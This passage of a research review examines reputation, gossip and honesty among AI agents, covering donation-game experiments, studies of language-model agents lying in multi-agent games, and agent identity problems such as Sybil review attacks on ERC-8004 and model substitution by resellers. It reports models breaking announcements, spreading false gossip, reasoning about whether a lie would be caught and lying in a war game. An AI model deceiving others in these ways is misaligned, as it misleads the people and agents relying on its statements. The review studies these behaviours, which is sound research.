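
The learners fail because defecting all the time is also an equilibrium. A good label is valuable only if partners treat agents with that label better, and at the start none do. In the donation game, helping earns more than defecting when more than a fraction C/B of future partners, here one in five, respond to the helper's reputation. Agents that act almost at random don't meet this condition, so each finds that defecting earns more. Once they all defect, the labels don't affect anyone's earnings. The labels also have no built-in meaning, so a group could cooperate just as well by helping agents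 labelled 0 and refusing those labelled 1, but only if everyone did so.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they replaced some learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners labelled 1. Cooperation rose suddenly once the fixed agents made up 20% of the group, about the share at which a good label starts to benefit its holder. The learners then adopted the same rule.

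The other remedy, "introspection", gave each agent an extra reward based on how well it would do against a copy of itself. A cooperator facing its copy earns B − C, while a defector earns nothing. Introspection alone raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some agents helped partners labelled 1 while others helped partners labelled 0. Adding 5% fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90%.

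Learning became harder when a randomly chosen agent, rather than a central record, assigned the labels. Agents earned nothing for labelling well, as in Odouard and Price's first model of gossip. Even with half of the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised this to 80%, and the agents then mostly settled on image scoring. In all these cases, the researchers supplied part of the solution, either by including agents that already knew the convention or by rewarding cooperative behaviour.

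Reputation may also work better alongside other mechanisms. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found that learners cooperated more when they could pay to punish their partners, especially if they could also choose partners and see reputations. They also point out that in an earlier experiment, which based reputation on an agent's last action alone, an agent could cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit that partner.

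### Calculating what a reputation is worth

Agents that learn from their earnings have trouble working out the value of a good reputation, because an agent that refuses to help may lose out many rounds later, when an agent it has never met refuses to help it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. Their learner calculates these delayed effects instead of waiting for them.

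The learner uses past encounters to build a model of how every other agent donates and gossips. It then calculates how a slightly larger donation would change the recipient's message, how that message would change the learner's reputation, and how much more the learner would receive from later donors. The calculation includes effects that pass through the reputations of third parties.

For example, suppose that donating one unit more makes the recipient's message 0.8 points more favourable. If a reputation is the average of ten messages, the first donor's reputation rises by 0.08 points. If later donors give 0.9 units more for each extra point, each gives the first donor 0.072 units more. With B at 5 and C at 1, the first donor gets an extra 0.36 from each later donation, so it gains overall from the larger gift if it expects at least three later donations.

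In the main test, the learner met two agents that followed fixed rules. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, while agents trained with standard methods ended up giving almost nothing. When each pair met only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation level, and it wrote the same gossip regardless of what it had seen.

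The learner benefited from raising the generous agent's reputation because that agent then gave more, not because the method rewarded accurate gossip. The test shows that a newcomer can learn to fit in with agents that already respond to reputation, but it doesn't show how a population could develop reputation from nothing.

### Gossip among language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 so that the recipient gains 5. Nine copies of the same model played under different names. Each pair met exactly once, so no agent could return a favour directly, and each agent was donor four times and recipient four times.

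Before choosing, the donor saw both players' resources and a history of its own encounters. In the gossip condition, it could also read all earlier public messages, and it was warned that the recipient would publish a permanent message about its choice. The recipient then picked one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote the message in fewer than 150 words. Other agents learned about the donor's choice only from this message.

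Each agent had instructions to maximise its own long-term payoff. In the main runs, these included how to check whether a strategy was an equilibrium. They also included a discount factor, equivalent to δ, which set the weight of each later round. If everyone helps agents with a good record and refuses the rest, a donor alternates between losing 1 and receiving 5. Its total is (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²), so helping is worthwhile if δ is more than 0.2. Without gossip, or with a known last round, a self-interested agent should never help.

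The table shows how often donors helped. δ was 0.99 except in the last column.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prediction for self-interested agents* | 0% | Up to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
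| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Gossip increased helping in all eight cases. Some figures are imprecise because each condition had only five runs. The standard errors for Gemini and Qwen3 with gossip exceed 20 percentage points.

Recipients usually praised donors who helped. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) mostly criticised refusals, while the others mostly described them neutrally. Some messages were false. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen3 agent accused a generous donor of defecting.

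The gossip also withstood some deliberate attacks. Agents helped a player less as reports of its refusals built up. When two attackers refused to help anyone, praised each other and slandered the rest, ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers with most models. Agents could check the public messages against their own experience.

Agents that use ordinary language also avoid the problem that the trial-and-error learners failed to solve. They don't have to invent a shared meaning for their signals, because words like "generous" already have one. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 98% to 20% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 94% to 10%. Telling the agents that 1 meant approval raised these rates to 99% and 81%.

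A simulated market came closer to the used-car dealer's situation. Six sellers chose the quality of their goods, and six buyers could post reviews. With reviews, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% to 99% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, but only from 0% to 13% for GPT-4o mini. The share barely changed for o4-mini, whose sellers already chose high quality 82% of the time without reviews.

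Earlier experiments gave agents more help. Zhu and colleagues point out that RepuNet, a reputation system that Ren and colleagues described in 2025, included altruistic agents from the start, much like the fixed agents among the trial-and-error learners. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes gave agents central access to information about others' encounters. Their games had a known end and self-interested agents shouldn't cooperate in them, so any cooperation must have come from something other than a correct calculation of self-interest. Neither design could show whether self-interested agents would support a reputation system through their own reports.

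### Which acts do language models approve of?

The rule a language model uses to judge others affects how much cooperation its judgements can support. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each prompt included the model's supposed opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was good or bad.

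All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing to help them. The models disagreed much more about how to treat bad recipients. Most approved of helping them, which fits Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that people think well of someone who helps a lazy colleague. Some also approved of refusing to help bad recipients, as under simple standing, while others condemned every refusal, as under image scoring. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

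Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who judged each other by these rules and imitated whoever earned the most. Helping gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up.

| Assessment rule | Cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Llama 3.3 70B's judgements supported the most cooperation when people shared opinions, but almost none when each person judged privately, because they resembled stern judging, which works badly when observers disagree. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, supported only moderate cooperation but held up better when people judged privately.

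GPT-4o's rule resembled simple standing, but it occasionally approved of refusing to cooperate with a good person, and this was enough to keep cooperation low. Nearly all the models' judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and even more with the situation described. Two observers using the same model could therefore disagree about equivalent acts.

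Instructions could change the models' judgements. The models that Pires and colleagues told to maximise cooperation moved towards image scoring, which is a reasonable choice when opinions are private but a poor one when everyone shares them.

### Cooperation without honesty, and honesty without cooperation

Agents that help each other aren't necessarily truthful. In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues let donors publish reports about their own actions alongside the recipients' messages. A donor who had helped had no reason to lie about it, so the overall share of true reports depends heavily on how many donors helped. The last column shows how often donors admitted refusing, assuming that every donor who helped told the truth.

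| Model | Donors who helped | True reports overall | Refusals admitted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | No refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | Too few to estimate |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 91% | Too few to estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 73% | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 22% | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 36% | 36% |
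| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | 0% |

The perfect score for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning doesn't show whether it would admit to a refusal. A donor that lied also risked contradiction by the recipient. One Qwen3 agent expected to be contradicted but reasoned that others might not know whom to believe in the first round. Qwen3 agents never helped each other, so they gained nothing by lying.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested honesty more directly. Groups of five agents, all copies of the same model, played ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, saw what the others announced and then acted. Afterwards, each agent saw what everyone had done and wrote a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short note about each of the others, to read before the next round. The researchers ran each game 20 times per model.

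| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, in a game where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 96.7%, when splitting a restaurant bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in the lowest-effort game | 61.9%, when one agent had to volunteer or everyone lost |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when fishing from a shared lake | 98.6%, when choosing whether to visit a bar that might be crowded |

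A broken announcement isn't always a lie, because agents could change their plans after hearing from the others. In the volunteering game, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements already differed from its private plan when it made them. In the games with the most broken announcements, the figure was above 90%. The models generated these plans as text, so the plans may not show how the models reached their decisions.

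Some models became more honest with experience. In a game about contributing to a common fund, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly every announcement in the first round but at most about one in ten by the end. But GPT-5.2 didn't improve in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and in a volunteering game its broken announcements rose from 10% to more than 30%.

The restaurant game is the clearest example of agents cooperating without being honest. Each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and the group splits the bill equally. Everyone earns 3 if all five order cheap meals and 2 if all five order expensive ones, but each agent earns more by ordering the expensive meal. Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. They broke 98.4% of their announcements and still earned almost 3 each.

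When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them at first promised cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced that they would make the selfish choice and order expensive meals. Their average trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while their earnings stayed at 2.

Receivers also have to act on what they learn, or a liar loses nothing. When a single Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it ordered cheap meals in response to their promises and earned 0.02 per round, while they earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent wrote trust scores after every round and had the information it needed to protect itself, but it kept responding to the promises, and the gap lasted all ten rounds.

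Every agent in this experiment had a record of the others' past behaviour. Testing whether the record itself makes agents honest requires comparing games with and without one. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a war game. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents competed for industry and weapons while using up a shared natural resource, and could declare whom they planned to attack. In some runs, each agent saw a summary of how often its neighbours' declarations had matched their actions.

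| | No record of truthfulness | Record of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resource left, no permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Natural resource left, explicit permission to lie | 46% | 61% |
| Agents surviving, no permission to lie | 26% | 32% |
| Agents surviving, explicit permission to lie | 40% | 47% |

The record helped agents survive and preserve the resource, but these outcomes don't measure whether it made them more truthful. Agents lied even without being told they could, and permission mainly led to more bluffs and diversions. They lied less when they could see how much of the resource was left, so truthfulness in this game also depended on things other than reputation.

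Such experiments are still uncommon. Shi and colleagues note that most earlier tests of deception by language models covered a single encounter or a very short series.

### What a language-model agent remembers

A language model doesn't learn from one round of these games to the next. It bases each decision on its training and on the text the surrounding program gives it. A record of past lies affects its choice only if the program includes it in the text.

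The simplest approach is to show each agent the full public log, as Zhu and colleagues did, which is manageable for 36 encounters. If every pair among 1,000 agents met once and each encounter added 50 words, the log would reach about 25 million words. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing the log elsewhere and retrieving only messages about the current partner. By the end, each partner would have been a donor about 500 times, so an agent would still have about 25,000 words to read.

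Retrieval can also leave out what an agent needs to interpret a message. To judge a report that Ann refused to help Bob, the agent needs earlier messages about Bob, and perhaps messages about whoever wrote those. A search for Ann's name would miss most of these messages.

A summary, such as the trust scores and notes in Shi and colleagues' games or the truthfulness records in the war game, is shorter still. Like the taxi firm's single score for its dealer, it leaves out details like how much was at stake. If the program discards the original log, an agent can't correct a mistaken summary.

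Adding written memory can evidently reduce cooperation as well as increase it. Zhu and colleagues' agents normally also saved reflections on how to improve their results. Without these reflections, Kimi-K2's rate of helping fell from 73% to zero and Qwen3's from 69% to zero, but Gemini's rose from 60% to 98%. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning stayed at 100%. Each condition had only five runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

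### Incentives or imitation?

An agent may be honest because it has worked out that lying will harm it later, or because its training text contains many examples of people valuing honesty. Both causes produce the same behavior whenever honesty benefits the agent, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the incentive and keep everything else the same.

Zhu and colleagues varied δ to see how it affected helping. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning never helped at δ = 0.1, where helping doesn't pay. It helped 80% of the time at 0.5, where helping does pay, and always helped at 0.99. Over the same three values, o4-mini helped 1%, 97% and 98% of the time. GPT-4o mini helped at least 99% of the time at all three values, and almost as often when it knew which round would be the last. Its behaviour looks more like a habit of helping than a response to whether helping pays, although it did help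 less when there was no gossip.

Even the models that followed the incentive may have been repeating a textbook answer without being able to apply it elsewhere. The donation game is a textbook example, and the instructions mentioned self-interest, the discount factor and how to find an equilibrium. When helping was to their advantage, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini still helped 100% of the time after the advice about equilibria was removed. Removing the advice when helping isn't to their advantage would be a harder test. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents' cooperation may depend partly on ideas about reputation and punishment in the agents' training text.

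A good test of honesty could build on the game in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026). An adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses a number. The receiver loses the square of the distance between this choice and the true number. The adviser wants the choice to be higher than the true number by a fixed bias b, and loses the square of its distance from that target. The benchmark uses a single encounter and compares neutral instructions with instructions to seek the highest payoff or to be honest.

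Suppose the game is repeated, every number is equally likely, and the receiver learns the truth after each round. A receiver who catches a lie ignores the adviser from then on and always chooses 0.5. The adviser gains up to b² from an exaggeration that is believed, while being believed is worth 1/12 per round. Under the basic condition for honesty, the adviser should always tell the truth if δ is at least b²/(b² + 1/12). This threshold is 0.32 for a bias b of 0.2 and 0.66 for a bias of 0.4.

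At a δ of 0.5, an adviser that responds to the incentive should be honest with the smaller bias and lie with the larger one when exaggerating would gain it the full amount. If it knows that the receiver keeps no record, it should lie with both. An adviser that only imitates honest people would have no reason to switch from honesty to lying under these conditions. Researchers should put the game in an unfamiliar story, so that a model can't pass by recognising the game.

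## Recognising an artificial agent and keeping its record

A ground squirrel can learn to ignore one unreliable caller because that caller's voice stays the same and no other squirrel can copy it. Software has no equivalent of this voice, since any program can reproduce another program's messages, and two copies of one program may write identically while working for different people. An artificial agent can store every lie it receives, but the record is useless unless it can tell which agent told each one.

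Recognising an artificial agent usually starts with a digital signature. The agent signs each message with a private key, a secret number that its owner keeps. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private key. A valid signature shows only that the sender had the private key. People can copy, sell or steal keys, and an owner can switch to a different program that uses the same key without telling anyone.

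Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each instance of an AI system an identifier. An instance is roughly one user's chat session. The identifier would link to information such as which system is running and what has gone wrong with it before. Existing access tokens usually identify only a user or a device, and don't work across services. A request may also include the AI system's name, but an attacker can copy it.

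### Discarding a bad name

Suppose the used-car dealer can reopen under a new name the morning after a customer catches him lying. If new names are free and customers fully trust newcomers, the lie does him no harm, however good the customers' records are.

Customers can restore the penalty by ignoring every newcomer for a while. With g = 3, v = 1 and δ = 0.95, a liar who comes back under a new name loses 2.71 if customers ignore newcomers for three rounds and 3.52 if they do so for four. The lie brought in 3, so customers must ignore newcomers for at least four rounds to make it unprofitable.

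Honest newcomers also have to wait to be trusted, because nobody can tell them from returning liars. An honest agent that customers trusted from the start could expect to earn 20. The wait reduces this by 3.71, or 19%, and about 19% of newcomers leave before anyone has believed them. The reduction is larger when agents stay for less time.

| δ | Rounds an agent can expect | Rounds a newcomer must wait | Share of earnings an honest newcomer loses |
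|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 34% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 7 | 79% |
| 0.75 | 4 | For ever | 100% |

If customers catch only half of all lies, the wait at a δ of 0.95 rises to eight rounds, and honest newcomers lose a third of their earnings.

The calculation assumes that an agent uses one name at a time. A program could register spare names early, let them age, and switch to one of them after each lie. A waiting period alone wouldn't stop this. The rule would also have to require each name to take part in real dealings while it waited, and software can do even that under many names at once.

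Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, detailed in an earlier version (Friedman and Resnick, 1999), players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma and can see the full history of every name. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If nobody ever made a mistake, players could trust newcomers by agreeing that everyone would defect for ever after anyone's first defection. A defector couldn't escape this punishment by changing names, but a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

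When players can make mistakes and the population is large, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect in return. If one player in 20 leaves each round, established players need to defect against newcomers only about 54% of the time, and average payoffs are still 97% of what full cooperation would give.

The loss is much smaller than in the dealer's case, partly because cheating brings in less. Also, an established player who defects gains half of what the newcomer loses, whereas nobody gains when customers ignore an honest dealer. For the same reason, Friedman and Resnick expected schemes that start newcomers on low stakes to be less efficient than ones that transfer something from newcomers to established players.

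Suspicion can also drive newcomers away. Friedman and Resnick quote a report about a girl who for months deceived an online support group of around 400 parents of premature babies. The group then began checking that people were parents, and the suspicious atmosphere put some newcomers off.

### Fees and names for life

An entry fee of about 3.2 per name could replace the wait. The fee would have to be slightly more than the gain from a lie, because a liar may leave before needing a new name. Someone receives the fee, so it isn't wasted as ignored honest signals are.

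But a fee that deters rich liars may exclude poor honest agents. If money matters a hundred times less to a rich owner than to a poor one, a fee large enough to deter the rich owner would be worth 320 to the poor one, who can expect to earn only 20.

Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues them one name for a given setting, such as an auction site. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify the name without seeing it, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Users can then stay anonymous but can't start again under a new name.

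| Rule for names (g = 3, v = 1, δ = 0.95) | What a caught liar loses | What an honest newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Free names, newcomers trusted | 0 | 0 |
| Free names, four-round wait | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Fee of 3.2 per name, newcomers trusted | 3.0 | 3.2, which someone else receives |
| One name for life, newcomers trusted | 19 | Nothing beyond the identity check |

A program has no single lifetime, because its owner can delete it and start another copy. So the intermediary would have to issue the name to the person or company that owns the agent, and that owner might borrow someone else's identity to get a second name.

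According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), companies that manage agent identities generally insist on tying every agent to a verified person or organisation. China's national agent-identity layer instead hides the identity of that person or organisation from all the businesses involved and reserves it for a legally authorised authority. This could help the authority punish fraud, but for reputation to work too, the businesses need to see a name that stays the same from one dealing to the next.

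### One owner, thousands of reviewers

An owner with many names can also use them to praise their own agent, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Listeners may mistake the names for independent witnesses, as with the five people repeating one accusation.

The best data come from ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain (a public ledger that no single organisation controls). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries: one to identify agents, one for reviews, and one for independent checks of agents' work. The first two went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026.

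In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as false when several had received their first funds from the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
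| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as false | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls a group of reviewers, but reviewers in the largest groups also behaved alike, moving from agent to agent with the same scores and labels. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task, so most reviewers may never have used the agent they rated.

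The designers acknowledged in a later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, that Sybil attacks were still possible, and expected others to build systems for rating the reviewers. That draft also required an agent to authorise each reviewer, which would have let agents avoid critics. In the version that Xiong and colleagues studied, the only restriction is that an agent's owner or operator can't review it, and an owner can get round this by opening another account.

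A single review can change an agent's standing. The registry's summary is a plain average, and scores have practically no size limit. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even if scores were capped at 100, one perfect review would lift the typical agent's average past 90. Posting a review on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments.

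Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, requiring evidence of payment, and limiting each owner's influence instead of each account's. A median alone wouldn't help much on BNB Smart Chain or Base, where flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the reviews. Evidence of payment wouldn't help much either, since an owner can pay their own agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee.

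*AgentValve* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage from false names without identifying them. Each agent decides how much it will risk on the agents it knows, and trust reaches strangers only through these links. If honest agents together risk at most $50 on a fraudster's group, the group can't take more than $50, whether it has ten names or ten thousand. An honest newcomer with no links gets nothing at first, so this method also makes newcomers wait.

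### Stolen and second-hand names

An impostor who signs messages with a trusted agent's key gains that agent's credibility and leaves it with the blame. The risk became apparent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site listed more than 2.8 million agents, each with a "karma" score. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an unprotected database had made it possible to take over any of the site's agents.

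Chan and colleagues recommend that anyone who can see an identifier should also be able to see when someone has compromised it, and that investigators shouldn't rely on identifiers alone. They add that owners may hesitate to lend an identifier because the borrower could damage its reputation.

An owner who is about to leave has no such reason to hesitate. Under ERC-8004, an owner can transfer an agent's identity and its reviews to someone else. In the dealer example, lying becomes profitable again if a liar can buy an established name for less than about 3.2, however long newcomers have to wait. Receivers could protect themselves by treating an agent as a newcomer after each change of owner, but they would not see the change if the owner handed over the key privately.

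### A different model behind the same name

An agent's owner may be honest about who they are and still change what is running. This already happens in the market for access to language models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 model connections at three resellers, and 11 failed a check that identifies models by their characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers.

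Individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up the results. A customer who discovered the substitution would have had little chance of damaging the seller's reputation.

Substitution is harder to catch when a reseller uses a different model for only some answers. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies run their own copy of the advertised model and measure how surprising each of the reseller's answers would be if that model had written it. They adjust for settings that affect all answers, then count the answers that are still very surprising. A check of 200 answers costs less than $0.16.

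The test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model wrote one answer in ten, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But with longer answers, it never detected the swap when one answer in ten came from the previous version of the same model from the developer's own platform. It also requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies keep private.

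Openly announced model changes are a problem too. Chan and colleagues propose giving a system a new identifier whenever its underlying model changes, because the old record may no longer apply. If receivers then treated the system as a newcomer, an honest agent that changed models every 12 rounds would spend a third of its time untrusted. If they ignored the change, the owner of a trusted agent could switch to a model that lies.

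Receivers can carry over part of an agent's record after an update. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old version is honest, and would be 60% sure about a newcomer. If there is an 80% chance that the update left the agent's honesty unchanged, they should be 88% sure about the new version (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). If they were only 5% sure that the old version was honest, the same calculation gives 16%. Bad records have to carry over too, because otherwise a liar could escape its record by announcing an update.

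### When copies should share a record

A developer may have a million copies of one model running at once. If they all behave alike, receivers can learn about them very quickly. A parent bird needs about 150 observations to detect a little extra begging, and receivers who each deal once with a different copy could together collect that many in an afternoon.

But Chan and colleagues point out that two instances of one system can behave differently because of their users' instructions, a malfunction or an attacker. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore defines an instance by its memory and history as well as its software, and calls for identifiers that distinguish clones.

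How much one copy's lie should count against the others depends on what caused it. Suppose a receiver's trust in one copy falls from 95% to 5%. If there is an 80% chance that the cause is in the shared model, trust in the other copies should fall to 23%. If there is only a 10% chance, because the owner had probably told the agent to lie, it should fall only to 86%. In that case, the receiver should be much more suspicious of that owner's other agents, even if they run on different models.

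A shared record can be a strong deterrent. If an operator runs 100 agents and one of them gains 3 by lying, receivers can make the operator lose 95 by ignoring all 100 for a single round. But the operator could have all 100 lie in the same round and gain 300. Receivers would then have to ignore them for four rounds to outweigh the gain, as they would for a single agent judged on its own record.

### Who should lose the reputation?

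Losing trust deters a lie only if the loss falls on someone who can influence what the agent says. A chat session that ends when its task is done has no later interactions, so receivers can't deter it by refusing to believe it again. Its operator, who supplies the instructions and profits from the results, usually has future dealings that a loss of trust would harm.

On Moltbook, human operators shape what agents say through configuration files, though some leave their agents more freedom than others. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that harmful activity there may reflect an operator's instructions, not an agent's own intent. Receivers often can't tell who the operator is. Agents don't have to link to one, and *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 71.1% of the accounts behind agents had no description and only a default picture. Agents' descriptions also revealed little, since 97.9%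 of agents never posted in a community that matched their description.

The developer matters when an agent bluffs because of how its model was trained, since the developer could reduce a general tendency to bluff. But developers can't read every operator's instructions, and penalising the whole model would also hurt honest operators.

| Source of the false statement | Whose record should suffer most |
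|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | All of that operator's agents |
| A tendency from training | Every agent using that version of the model |
| An attacker's hidden instructions | Agents with the same weakness, until someone fixes it |
| A reseller's substituted model | Everything that reseller sells |

A receiver usually sees only the false statement and has to guess its source. Recording each incident against several names would help. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, so an agent can't escape blame by delegating.

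According to *AI Identity* (2026), no country had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

### Ratings and retaliation

Even with reliable names, the record depends on which reviews people are willing to write. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other publicly, and either could wait to see the other's rating before giving their own. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) showed how this discouraged complaints.

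Bolton and colleagues analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides gave a poor rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases, often within a day of the buyer. The two ratings were also much more strongly correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Sellers were evidently retaliating against buyers who rated them poorly. Two-thirds of users had no negative ratings, although another study estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

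They compared two remedies. One hides both ratings until both sides have submitted them or the deadline has passed. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, made this change in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers also received fewer ratings, perhaps because neither side could now encourage a good rating by giving one first.

The other remedy lets buyers add detailed ratings that sellers can't answer. eBay adopted it in 2007, after laboratory experiments in which changes to the rating system led to more accurate information, more trust and more efficient trade. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) later found that more accurate ratings had improved eBay's market mainly because sellers behaved better, not because bad sellers left. This would be expected if reputation deters dishonesty as well as exposing it.

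ERC-8004 makes each review public immediately, and the reviewer may itself be an agent that receives reviews, so an agent could retaliate against a bad review, as eBay's users once could. Artificial agents could do this faster and more consistently than people do. Publishing both sides' reviews at the same time would be an easy improvement.

### Certificates for agents without a record

A newcomer could pay an independent expert to check a claim instead of waiting to build a reputation. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied how sellers choose between paying for such a check and relying on their reputation, using 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards, whose value depends heavily on condition. Sellers had paid a grading company in 4% of listings, described the card's condition themselves in 33%, and made no claim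 in the rest.

Sellers with better reputations were more likely to grade their own cards, and buyers paid them more when they did. Expensive cards were more likely to have a professional grade. The listings don't show which self-assigned grades were true, but the pattern fits a model in which false claims damage a seller's reputation and professional grading costs money.

In the model, 30% of cards are good, bad cards are worthless, and a certificate costs 0.2. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and a seller who makes a false claim loses future earnings equal to half their reputation. A seller with a reputation of 0.8 would therefore lose 0.4 by lying, so buyers can fully trust that seller's own grades for cards worth up to 0.57. Buyers only partly believe the seller's claims about cards worth between 0.57 and 0.86, and above 0.86 the seller does better by paying for a certificate. A seller with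 no reputation can't make a believable claim about any card, but can profitably certify one worth more than 0.29.

An AI agent could pay an auditor to confirm what it can do or how often its claims are true. Chan and colleagues imagine an auditor that checks an agent's history for signs of hijacking and adds the result to its identifier. But an operator can change an agent's instructions the day after the audit, so a certificate should name the exact version audited and lapse when anything changes. ERC-8004's third registry could hold such certificates, but Xiong and colleagues found that nobody had put it into service on any of the three blockchains by mid-May 2026.
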